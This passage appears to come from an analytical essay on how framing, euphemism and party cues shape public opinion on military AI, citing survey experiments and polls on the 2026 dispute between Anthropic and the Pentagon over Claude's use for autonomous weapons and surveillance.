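Defenders of technical language can fairly reply that a technical term is sometimes more informative. A neutron bomb produces about six times the prompt radiation of an ordinary warhead of the same yield, with slightly less blast and heat, so "enhanced radiation" describes it better than "neutron" does. The evasive part of the official name was "device". "Targeted killing" includes the word "killing" and leaves open whether the killing was legal, which "assassination" usually doesn't. Military lawyers also need a term for unintended harm to civilians and their property, which "dead civilians" doesn't cover.

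A term can be precise and still mislead. "Clean bomb" correctly describes a weapon that produces proportionally less fallout, but Cohn points out that it implies radiation is the only dirty part of killing people. A better test than precision is whether listeners would feel misled if they later learned the full facts. "Targeted killing" does fairly well on this test, but "surgically clean" does badly when it describes an attack that would kill millions of people.

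Blunt names also limit what officials can achieve with euphemisms. In the interrogation experiments, "torture" had a larger effect than any of the softer labels, so opponents may gain more from getting a blunt name accepted than officials gain from inventing a mild one. However, the blunt name "killer robots" had no detectable effect of this kind in Carpenter's surveys.

A government may also lose trust once people see through its euphemisms, though the evidence is indirect. Walker found that careful wording avoids most, though not all, of the reputational damage of lying, but the speakers were strangers and nobody caught them hiding anything. Partisans' hostility toward the other side's terms suggests that the damage is greater when listeners suspect a motive. If an army describes its software as decision support and reporters then find that officers had 18 seconds per target, it would probably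 lose more trust than an army that had published its review times from the start. No experiment seems to have tested this.

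## Party cues and named politicians

In Walker's experiments, partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's vocabulary. Naming a politician in a poll question makes it even clearer which side a position belongs to. Respondents may then follow the party cue and pay less attention to the policy.

Following a cue can be sensible because few voters have time to learn how a targeting system works, but many know which politicians usually agree with them. A voter who adopts the position of a senator they trust on defense will often reach the same view they would have reached after a week of reading. This shortcut fails when the senator is wrong or has motives the voter doesn't know about.

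The political scientist John Zaller built cue-taking into his model of public opinion, and Adam Berinsky extended the model to wars. As Guisinger and Saunders (2016) summarize the account in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, support for government policy rises among well-informed people when leaders of both parties agree, but when leaders disagree, people follow those who share their outlook. People have to notice a cue to follow it, so cue-taking isn't limited to the uninformed. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* reports that where party leaders openly disagree, college-educated Republicans and Democrats tend to differ more than less educated ones.

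Berinsky tested the effect of party cues in June 2006, at a low point in the Iraq war, by asking 4,019 American adults about a hypothetical military intervention in South Korea. Support was 12 to 22 points higher when people read that both parties backed the intervention than when they read that both opposed it. According to Guisinger and Saunders, information about casualties had no significant effect. But hearing that Democratic politicians were in favor did not raise support among Democrats, and hearing that Republican politicians were in favor lowered it.

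### Cohen's welfare experiments

The best-known evidence for cue-taking comes from *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003). Cohen showed students with strong party loyalties what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. Some read about a generous plan, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and job training. Others read about a harsh plan, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. They also read either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. The 72 students in the analysis rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

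| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked the harsh plan when Democrats backed it, and conservatives liked the generous plan when Republicans backed it. In a second experiment, liberals who read nothing about the parties' positions preferred the generous plan, 4.75 to 3.31, so they could tell the plans apart. Students in the first experiment seemed unaware of the cue's influence. They rated the plan's details (5.71 out of 7) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) as far more important to their view than what typical Democrats or Republicans believe (3.25).

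Cohen argues that the party cue changes what people take a policy to be. A Republican who hears that Republicans back a job training program may assume that it teaches useful skills, but might otherwise have assumed that it gives money away. This resembles Rasinski's explanation of why "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" get such different answers. Cohen's fourth experiment supports this account. The third, with 31 conservatives, gives it less support, because the thoughts that students listed about each plan did not shift toward their party's position as Cohen had predicted. The third experiment does count against another explanation, that people stop reading once they know where their party stands. Students who learned the parties' positions remembered about as many details of the plans as those who didn't, and said they had read the report just as carefully.

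These effects are probably larger than an ordinary poll would find. Each average in the table comes from only about nine students, whom Cohen chose for their partisanship. The parties were almost unanimous, and the report quoted politicians giving reasons, so it mixed a party cue with arguments. When Cohen dropped the quotations and told liberals only that Democrats opposed the generous plan, support still fell sharply, from 5.20 to 4.07, though this result comes from 29 people.

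### When party cues matter less

Cohen expected party cues to work best when a policy is ambiguous and the party's values bear on it. Guisinger and Saunders tested the limits of cues with nine experiments in a 2012 survey of 2,000 Americans. For each foreign policy question, a control group read only some background. The other three groups also read an expert opinion, credited to experts in general, Democratic experts or Republican experts. The opinion was the same for all three groups, so differences among them show the effect of the source.

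The table gives the share of the control group who agreed with the experts on three of the issues, and the change in points when people read the expert opinion.

| Expert position | Respondents | Control group | Experts in general | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| | Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
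| Limit greenhouse gases with cap and trade | Democrats | 58% | +1 | 0 | −11 |
| | Republicans | 18% | 0 | 0 | +11 |
| Oppose an airstrike on Iran's nuclear program | Democrats | 60% | +3 | +2 | +7 |
| | Republicans | 22% | +5 | +3 | +6 |

Few people in either party agreed with the experts about China's currency, and the parties were not far apart, so the experts' opinion persuaded people whoever it came from. The parties were already far apart on cap and trade, a system of tradable emission permits, and only the Republican version of the opinion changed anyone's view. It made Democrats less supportive of a policy they usually favor. Ma and Miles (2025) found a similar reaction, with support for a hypothetical trade agreement falling when people read that the other party favored it.

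On Iran, the Republican version cut Republican support for an airstrike from 58% to 44%. More than half of those who changed their answer switched to "don't know" rather than to opposition. Military intervention in Syria hardly fit the pattern. The parties mostly agreed on it, yet the messages had small effects in 2012 and almost none when Guisinger and Saunders repeated the experiment in August 2013, when US airstrikes seemed imminent. They suspect that war-weariness had made people hard to persuade.

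Although the full sample was large, each version of the survey had only about 235 Democrats and 185 Republicans, so it could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 to 15 points within each party when support is near 50%. Neutral experts could therefore have moved opinion on cap and trade by several points even though the survey found no effect.

Cues also compete with what other people think. In July 2014, when Israel attacked Hamas in Gaza, the US Senate unanimously blamed Hamas for the conflict, but in a Pew poll 29% of Democrats blamed Hamas and 26% blamed Israel. *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (Kertzer and Zeitzoff, 2017) tries to explain such disagreements with five experiments on about 4,500 Americans. Participants read a made-up news article about a policy such as sending more US forces to Asia. Depending on the version, the article reported which politicians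 were in favor, what other people in the survey thought, both, or neither.

Other respondents' views shifted support consistently, and influenced it at least as much as politicians' views did. The effect of politicians varied widely by issue, and Trump voters cared much less than others about what party elites in Washington thought. Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* also finds that people's general attitudes to using force and to America's role in the world mattered more than either kind of cue. The researchers could not randomize these attitudes, so their effects are not fully comparable with those of the cues. If other people's opinions are persuasive, a headline saying that most Americans support one side in a dispute could also shift opinion.

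Party leaders' cues do not seem to make people ignore arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 issues, with cues from Donald Trump or Joe Biden that contradicted the messages. The leaders' positions often had more influence than the arguments, but the arguments worked about as well with a contrary cue as without one. For example, suppose that half of Democrats support a weapons program, that an argument against it lowers their support by 4 points, and that Biden's endorsement raises it by 10 (invented figures). Under the pattern the study found, support among Democrats who got both would be 56%. If the endorsement made them ignore the argument, it would be 60%. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed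 the data and got the same result.

This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's study, in which students gave the plan's content almost no weight once they knew the parties' positions. The later experiment is stronger evidence because it covered many real issues and didn't rely on a few dozen committed students. It also suggests why neutral experts seemed to have no effect on opinions about cap and trade. Rand says in *Have We Become Too Partisan to Be Swayed?* that arguments change minds only a little at a time, and Guisinger and Saunders could easily have missed a small change.

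### Two polls on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early AI policy had broad bipartisan support, partly because there were no established party cues, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies. Democrats and Republicans still largely agreed on autonomous weapons in 2025. In the University of Maryland poll that gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning the weapons, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans supported one, according to CISSM, the university's center for security studies.

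A dispute in early 2026 then linked politicians to the subject. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded broader access. Two polls covered the dispute within three weeks.

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters between March 8 and 12 for its report *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

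| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | ITIF | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant is unconstitutional | ITIF | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used | ITIF | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as autonomous weapons | ITIF | 58% | 43% | 15 |
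| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | ITIF | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Opposed to using emergency laws to make an AI company comply | ITIF | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The parties agree on the principles and disagree more as the questions get closer to what the administration was doing. If about a third of respondents in the ITIF poll belonged to each party, chance alone could produce gaps of around 5 points, so the pattern is much too large to be noise. In the same poll, 65% of Republicans said that companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants otherwise, and 54% supported emergency laws to force a company to comply. At least 19% of Republicans must have held both views.

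The gap in the Change Research poll most resembles cue-taking. Respondents were told that Anthropic's rules limit military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions. Only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic, though two weeks earlier 43% had told Morning Consult that companies should be allowed to restrict their technology. Among Democrats, the corresponding figure rose from 58% to 78%. Wording that was simply more favorable to Anthropic should have moved both parties in the same direction.

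Most people also knew little about the dispute, which is when a cue should be most useful. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, and 12% had heard "a lot". Some of the voters Change Research polled may have first read about the dispute in the poll question, and Hegseth may have been the only name in it they recognized.

### Other explanations for the party gap

The two polls are not an experiment, and several other differences between them could have widened the gap.

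The questions covered different things. A Republican could think companies in general may restrict their products and still think Anthropic was wrong, because it had taken a $200 million Pentagon contract. Some Trump voters gave Change Research this reason, including one who said the company couldn't accept the money and then dictate how the government used the technology. This argument is about the facts of the case, and someone could also make it if the defense secretary were a Democrat.

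Change Research also asked, without naming anyone, what should happen when a company doesn't want the military to use its software for some purposes. 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use it regardless. When the question described the actual dispute, 47% chose Anthropic and 31% chose Hegseth. Hegseth's name may have drawn people to the military's side, but so may the lack of a compromise option in that question. A party breakdown of the unnamed question would help, but Change Research's summary doesn't include one.

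The samples and dates may matter too. Registered voters probably follow politics more closely than other adults and have firmer party loyalties. Between the two polls, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic sued. Change Research's respondents were therefore judging a more serious conflict, which more people had probably heard about.

Republicans and Democrats also differ in what they want the military to do. In the ITIF poll, 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the US to regulate AI. Someone who supports these weapons and trusts the US to regulate AI has reason to side with the Pentagon whoever runs it. Kertzer and Zeitzoff's results suggest that such attitudes can outweigh a cue.

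General opinion of AI companies, however, does not explain the gap well. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Axios Harris reputation poll found that Democrats' views of these companies had worsened since 2024, while Republicans' views had improved. If people had judged Anthropic as a typical AI company, Republicans would probably have been the ones to take its side.

Party loyalty alone doesn't seem to explain people's views. Among Republicans who already knew about the dispute in February, 44% called penalizing Anthropic necessary for national security, 39% called it overreach and 16% were unsure, even though they presumably knew that a Republican administration was imposing the penalties. Republicans had also been lukewarm about the "Department of War" name, which their own president chose. In the Change Research poll, Independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%, a split much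 closer to that of Democrats than of Republicans. Hegseth's name may have mainly pulled Republicans toward the Pentagon, while most other people judged the dispute as they would have anyway. Independents may also have disliked Hegseth, in which case his name influenced them too.

### Experiments on cues and AI policy

Apparently no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 has told randomly selected participants that a party or a named leader supports an AI policy and then measured support for the policy, though two come close.

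Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement had more effect on people who initially held the opposite view, which narrowed disagreement. Participants were not told which party or leader made the statement, however. Guisinger and Saunders found that unlabeled messages shift opinion on unpolarized issues and that party labels divide people on polarized ones, so the same statements might well have widened disagreement if they had been attributed to a politician.

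*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for AI regulation. The survey asked each person about a Republican or Democratic candidate, chosen at random, who took one of three randomly assigned positions, such as making AI companies liable for harm to children. The experiment measures how a position affects the candidate's appeal, so it does not test whether the candidate's party affects support for the position, as a study of cue-taking would.

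The same survey showed people quotations about AI without the speakers' names. It found that 44% agreed with Republican Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against the working man, and 35% agreed with White House AI adviser David Sacks's call for less red tape for AI companies. Showing the names to half the sample would have tested leader cues. That test would have been useful because the two men are on the same side politically but disagree about AI.

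Research on other subjects gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested messages about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, a technology that, like military AI, few people have experience with. On a scale from 0 to 10, support among Republicans was 3.48 when the messenger was from the other party and 3.85 when the messenger was from their own. Among Democrats it was 5.54 and 5.95. The messenger's party changed support by about 0.4 points, while Republicans and Democrats were about 2 points apart in both cases. *Endorsements vs. information*, which studied COVID-19 messages, found larger divisions when the endorser was Trump, while nonpartisan information from experts rarely polarized people.

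These results make it unlikely that Hegseth's name alone produced the whole 64-point gap, though a real official in a real conflict may be a stronger cue than an unnamed messenger. A split-ballot experiment could measure the effect of his name. One group would read that "the Pentagon" wants unconditional access and another that "Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth" does, with everything else the same. Ideally, a third group would read about "an AI company" instead of Anthropic, since the company's name may also have become a cue.

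The two-version experiment wouldn't need an unusually large sample if the name has a big effect. With 1,541 voters, a third of them Republicans, about 257 Republicans would see each wording, enough to detect a change of about 12 points among them. The share of Republicans on the company's side differed by 29 points between the two polls, so if Hegseth's name accounted for even half of that, the experiment would probably detect it. Detecting an effect of only about 4 points, similar to the one for geoengineering, would take roughly 2,450 Republicans per wording.

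## Competing messages and the duration of framing effects

Most experiments so far have shown people one side of an argument and measured their opinions minutes later. Public debate about military AI rarely follows this pattern. When the Pentagon announces a new system, critics respond, journalists report both sides, and pollsters may not ask about it for weeks. A framing effect measured in one survey session could be much smaller by the time it could influence a vote or a budget.

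*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing in a meta-analysis. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in the more realistic experiments where frames competed, and negligible effects on behavior. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. On a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, those would be about 25 and 10 percentage points.

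The reminders about drone strikes that Alparone and colleagues tested had an effect close to "small", even without opposing arguments. The medium average effect may also be somewhat too high. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) cites evidence that researchers are far less likely to write up survey experiments that find no effect.

The result for behavior is a reason for caution about research on military AI, which almost never measures behavior. The nearest measure is the petition question in the "torture" experiment, but saying you would sign a petition is closer to an attitude than to an act.

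### When people hear both sides

Druckman and Dennis Chong, another political scientist, ran the best-known experiments on competing frames. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), participants read about a proposal to limit urban growth. Some read that it would preserve open space, some that it would have economic costs, and some read both arguments. A separate group had already rated the strength of various arguments, so the experiments could test strong frames against weak ones. A strong frame had a clear effect when people read it alone, but two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. Repeating a weak frame did little to increase its effect, and a weak frame set against a strong one could backfire.

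A simple model that Coppock uses shows how two frames can cancel out. A person's answer $Y$ is a weighted sum of considerations:

$$Y=\sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the answer the person would give if consideration $j$ were the only one, and $w_j$ is the weight that consideration gets. For example, someone might rate the battlefield system that destroys enemy units without a human deciding on each attack at 6 out of 7 when thinking only of the soldiers it protects, and at 2 when thinking only of a machine deciding whom to kill. The numbers in this example are invented.

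| What the person has just read | Weight on protecting soldiers | Weight on the machine deciding | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| "It protects soldiers" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| "A machine decides whom to kill" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Both messages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

An experiment that gave the two opposing messages to separate groups would find a gap of 1.6 points between the groups, but if everyone read both messages, it would find no change. Bingaman and colleagues found a similar pattern with hopeful and fearful messages about AI, but the effects were small, so their experiment is only weak evidence that opposing messages cancel each other out.

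The average can be unchanged even if some people haven't returned to their original opinions. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued in 2004 that hearing both sides helps people choose the side that fits their values. Hawkish readers might then support the system more and others less, leaving the average at 4.0 but increasing disagreement. Researchers can check for this by reporting the spread of answers or by splitting the results by values they measured beforehand.

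Ordinary conversation can counter a framing effect, as an opposing campaign can. In a 2003 experiment on a campaign finance bill, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found that framing effects disappeared among people who discussed the bill with others who had read the opposite frame.

### How fast effects fade

Coppock ran 18 survey experiments with 60 comparisons between people who got a message and people who didn't. Most of the experiments repeated other researchers' studies, including one by Chong and Druckman. About ten days later, he asked the same people the same questions without showing the messages again. On average, the effect in the second survey was about half the effect in the first.

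New information lasted longer than framing. In the model, a fact adds a new consideration, whereas a frame only changes the weights for a while, and they drift back as people think about other things. To check whether people were merely repeating remembered answers, Coppock also made changes such as altering the layout of the response options, which made almost no difference. However, he mostly chose studies whose original effects were large, so his average may not apply to a subtle change of name.

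The earlier studies that Coppock reviews disagree widely:

| Message | Outcome | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about political strategy in the enlargement of the European Union (EU) | Cynicism, 5-point scale | 0.44 | 0.02 after one week |
| A bill described in terms of special interests | Support, 7-point scale | 0.71 | 0.41 after ten days |
| Economic benefits of admitting Bulgaria and Romania to the EU | Support, 7-point scale | 1.1 | 0.81 after two weeks |
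| News story for or against regulating hog farms | Support, percentage points | 24.1 | 25.2 after three weeks |

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Only about half of the participants in Druckman and Nelson's study of special interests completed the second survey. The later effect of 0.41 was therefore not significantly different from zero, but it also wasn't significantly different from the original 0.71, so a researcher could report either that the effect vanished or that it lasted.

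The effects of longer or repeated messages seem to last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading an opinion piece shifted views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people through five surveys about climate change. One week after a single message, 32% of its effect remained, compared with 83% after three messages. But three messages didn't persuade people any more than one did, and their advantage in durability was gone after eight weeks, when only 6 to 8% of people remained persuaded.

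The effect of a conversation can last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants discussed political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after such conversations. The effect of talking to an AI system was much smaller by then but still detectable, while the effect of talking to human persuaders was not detectable. A press release is more like a static message, which was clearly less persuasive than a conversation in the British study.

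The influence of party cues also fades, but not immediately. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt gave Americans party cues on five policy issues and found that about half of the influence remained three days later.

Because effects fade, the order of messages matters. In 2010 Chong and Druckman reported two experiments that varied the order in which people received opposing messages. Messages that arrived together neutralized each other. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about each message as they read it gave more weight to the first one.

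In the invented example, the message about protecting soldiers raised the rating from 4.0 to 4.8. If half of that gain fades in ten days, the rating falls to 4.4. An equally strong opposing message then lowers it by 0.8 to 3.6, whereas the same message on the first day would only have returned it to 4.0. Waiting therefore gives the opponent a lower final rating, but it leaves the first message unanswered for ten days.

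Apparently nobody has published a test of how long a frame about military AI lasts.

### Which opinions resist

Framing may not move people with firm opinions much, even at first. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on whether a person holds the view as a moral conviction and whether the person cares about the weapon itself or its results. Combining these two dimensions gives four types, which Horowitz and Maxey (2020) named in a working-paper version. The types are roughly as follows, with an example of how each might think.

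| | Cares about results | Cares about the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong moral conviction** | Moral outcome: "Use whichever weapon kills fewer civilians" | Moral instinct: "A machine should never decide to kill" |
| **Weak moral conviction** | Operational outcome: "Use whichever weapon works better" | Technology skeptic: "I don't trust machines with this" |

How strongly people feel is therefore a poor guide to whether they will change their minds. Someone of the "moral outcome" type may passionately oppose autonomous weapons but switch sides on learning that they kill fewer civilians. That information gives someone of the "moral instinct" type no reason to switch, because their objection does not depend on the weapons' error rate.

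In two national surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. These findings help settle the earlier dispute between Horowitz and Carpenter over whether opposition is moral or depends on context, because for many people it can be both.

Other studies suggest that a substantial minority of Americans would resist even quite strong arguments for autonomous weapons. When Rosendorf and colleagues told Americans that the human-piloted drone was much more likely to hit civilians, about a third still chose it. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 32% opposed developing autonomous weapons even if other countries had built them first. These may not be the same people, and some in the first group may have doubted the numbers.

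The reasons people give may not be their real ones, so the claim about stability needs a harder test, in which researchers classify people by their reasons and then give them new facts weeks later. Principled objections may also weaken, since concern for dignity was less closely linked to people's choices when the human-piloted drone was the riskier option.

### Opinion in 2018, 2020 and since

If the effects of single messages fade and opposing messages cancel out, national opinion should change slowly. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 the same questions, with answers on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive).

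| Use of autonomous technology | 2018 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | −0.17 |
| Weapons, for a mission of high importance to national security | 2.37 | 2.31 | −0.06 |
| Cyber defense | 2.57 | 2.36 | −0.21 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | −0.11 |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | +0.06 |

If answers vary by about a point around the average, samples of this size can reliably detect changes of about 0.13, so the declines in support for weapons and cyber defense are probably real, though small. Support for surgery also fell, so part of the decline may reflect less favorable views of AI in general. In 2020, support for the weapons in general and support for using them in an important mission differed by 0.28, more than any change over the two years.

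People who knew more about AI and used it more were more supportive of every application except weapons. Growing familiarity with AI may therefore do little to raise support for autonomous weapons. But the evidence is mixed, because people who used AI at home or at work were somewhat more supportive of these weapons too.

No later survey seems to have repeated these questions. The nearest comparison is between Horowitz's 2016 experiment, where 38% of respondents given no context supported autonomous weapons and 48% opposed them, and Gallup's 2025 survey, where 39% were in support and 48% opposed. The match is partly coincidence, because Horowitz asked about autonomous weapons in general and Gallup asked about the US developing AI-enabled ones. Still, the results show no sign of a large shift over nine years in which AI became an everyday product. NORC could show that most wording gaps in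 its spending questions were stable for 20 years only because it kept the same wording, and nobody has done that for autonomous weapons.

### An announcement that opponents answer within hours

Suppose a government announces that a new AI system will keep soldiers out of danger, and campaigners reply the same day that it lets a machine choose whom to kill. Suppose also that 30% of the public sees the announcement and 30% sees the reply, including 20% who see both, and that each message moves support by 6 points among the people who see it (invented figures). Support stays about the same among those who see both. It rises 6 points among the 10% who see only the announcement and falls 6 points among the 10% who see only the reply. A national poll would show no change in average support, even though support had shifted in these two groups.

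It would miss a 12-point gap between people who saw only one side's message and people who saw only the other's. If the two groups follow different media because they belong to different parties, the exchange will have pushed the parties apart. At the rate of decay Coppock found, about half of this gap would be gone ten days later unless both sides kept repeating their messages.

A single announcement is more likely to have a lasting effect if it contains a fact that people didn't know and opponents can't easily dispute, such as a measured error rate. People who judge the weapon by its results would then have a reason to change their minds that doesn't depend on remembering a phrase. Similarly, if campaigners can show that an earlier version of the system killed civilians by mistake, the effect of their reply will probably outlast that of an announcement that only stresses a purpose people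 already knew about.

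## Company announcements and public opinion

Between February 26 and 28, 2026, Anthropic, the Trump administration and OpenAI made announcements about military AI, each stressing a different consideration. The announcements were much like the invented exchange between a government and campaigners, but they came with real decisions. The administration cut off one company, and the Pentagon signed a contract with another. How much the wording could have mattered depends partly on what each party committed to do in its announcement.

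### Promises and contract terms

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google published new principles without that list, promising human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then dropped the second phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons.

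These revisions changed what the companies allowed themselves to do, so a drop in trust after reading them would be mainly an information effect. OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" uses covered an army's payroll software as well as its missiles. Someone who read that OpenAI had lifted the ban might picture a weapon, but the new text mostly allowed uses such as planning evacuation routes, which people in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues liked much better than weapons.

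A company can also rewrite its own principles whenever it likes. A contract is harder to change because it involves another party, but its strength depends on its wording. "Shall not" creates a duty, and a company can respond to a breach, for example by ending the contract. "Is not intended for" only describes the seller's intention. If a contract stated that a system "is not intended for domestic surveillance" (a hypothetical clause), a customer who used it that way would probably not be in breach. Even a "shall not" clause forbids little if it has enough conditions.

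### "Any lawful use"

In a memo on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into all its contracts for AI services. These terms let the military use a company's AI for anything the law permits, without any stricter limits set by the company. One section of the memo is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

A company's ban therefore matters most for legal acts that the company objects to. Amodei (2026) gives an example in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and powerful AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. Under "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon could ask an AI model to do this as long as no law forbade it, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would rule it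 out.

The phrase "any lawful purpose" can sound strict or permissive, depending on whether a listener notices "lawful" or "any". A pollster could test this with an equivalence frame, asking half the sample about letting the military use AI "for any lawful purpose" and the other half about letting it use AI "for anything the law does not forbid". Many people describe the same demand as "unrestricted" use, as Fortune (2026) did in reporting Anthropic's refusal, but that word isn't equivalent because it leaves out the legal limit. Critics could reply that the limit is weaker than it sounds because the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. That is a factual dispute, though, and using "unrestricted" in a poll question presumes the critics are right.

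### The dispute of February and March 2026

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

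On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

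Amodei refused on February 26, giving a different kind of reason for each ban. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. In Horowitz and Maxey's terms, his view of the weapons depends on results. A voter who thinks a machine should never decide to kill might side with Anthropic without sharing its reason.

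The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Trump's post was a much clearer party cue than anything in the polls. It came two days after ITIF's survey and more than a week before Change Research's, so it could have moved Republicans away from Anthropic before they saw Hegseth's name in a question.

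The Pentagon argues, and Amodei accepts, that the military and not a private company makes military decisions. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the rest of the Pentagon's case. Michael pointed to Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change the model's guardrails, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The episode led Michael to question whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. That would be a serious problem because the military had come to depend on one supplier. Until recently, Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to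 Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes the argument without accusing Anthropic of bad faith. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, points to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential tool reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who has planned an operation around that tool needs to know before it begins whether the supplier reads the contract differently.

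Anthropic replied that it had no such control, since its limits were purely contractual and it could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. It suggested that the episode over the foreign operation was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. He called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

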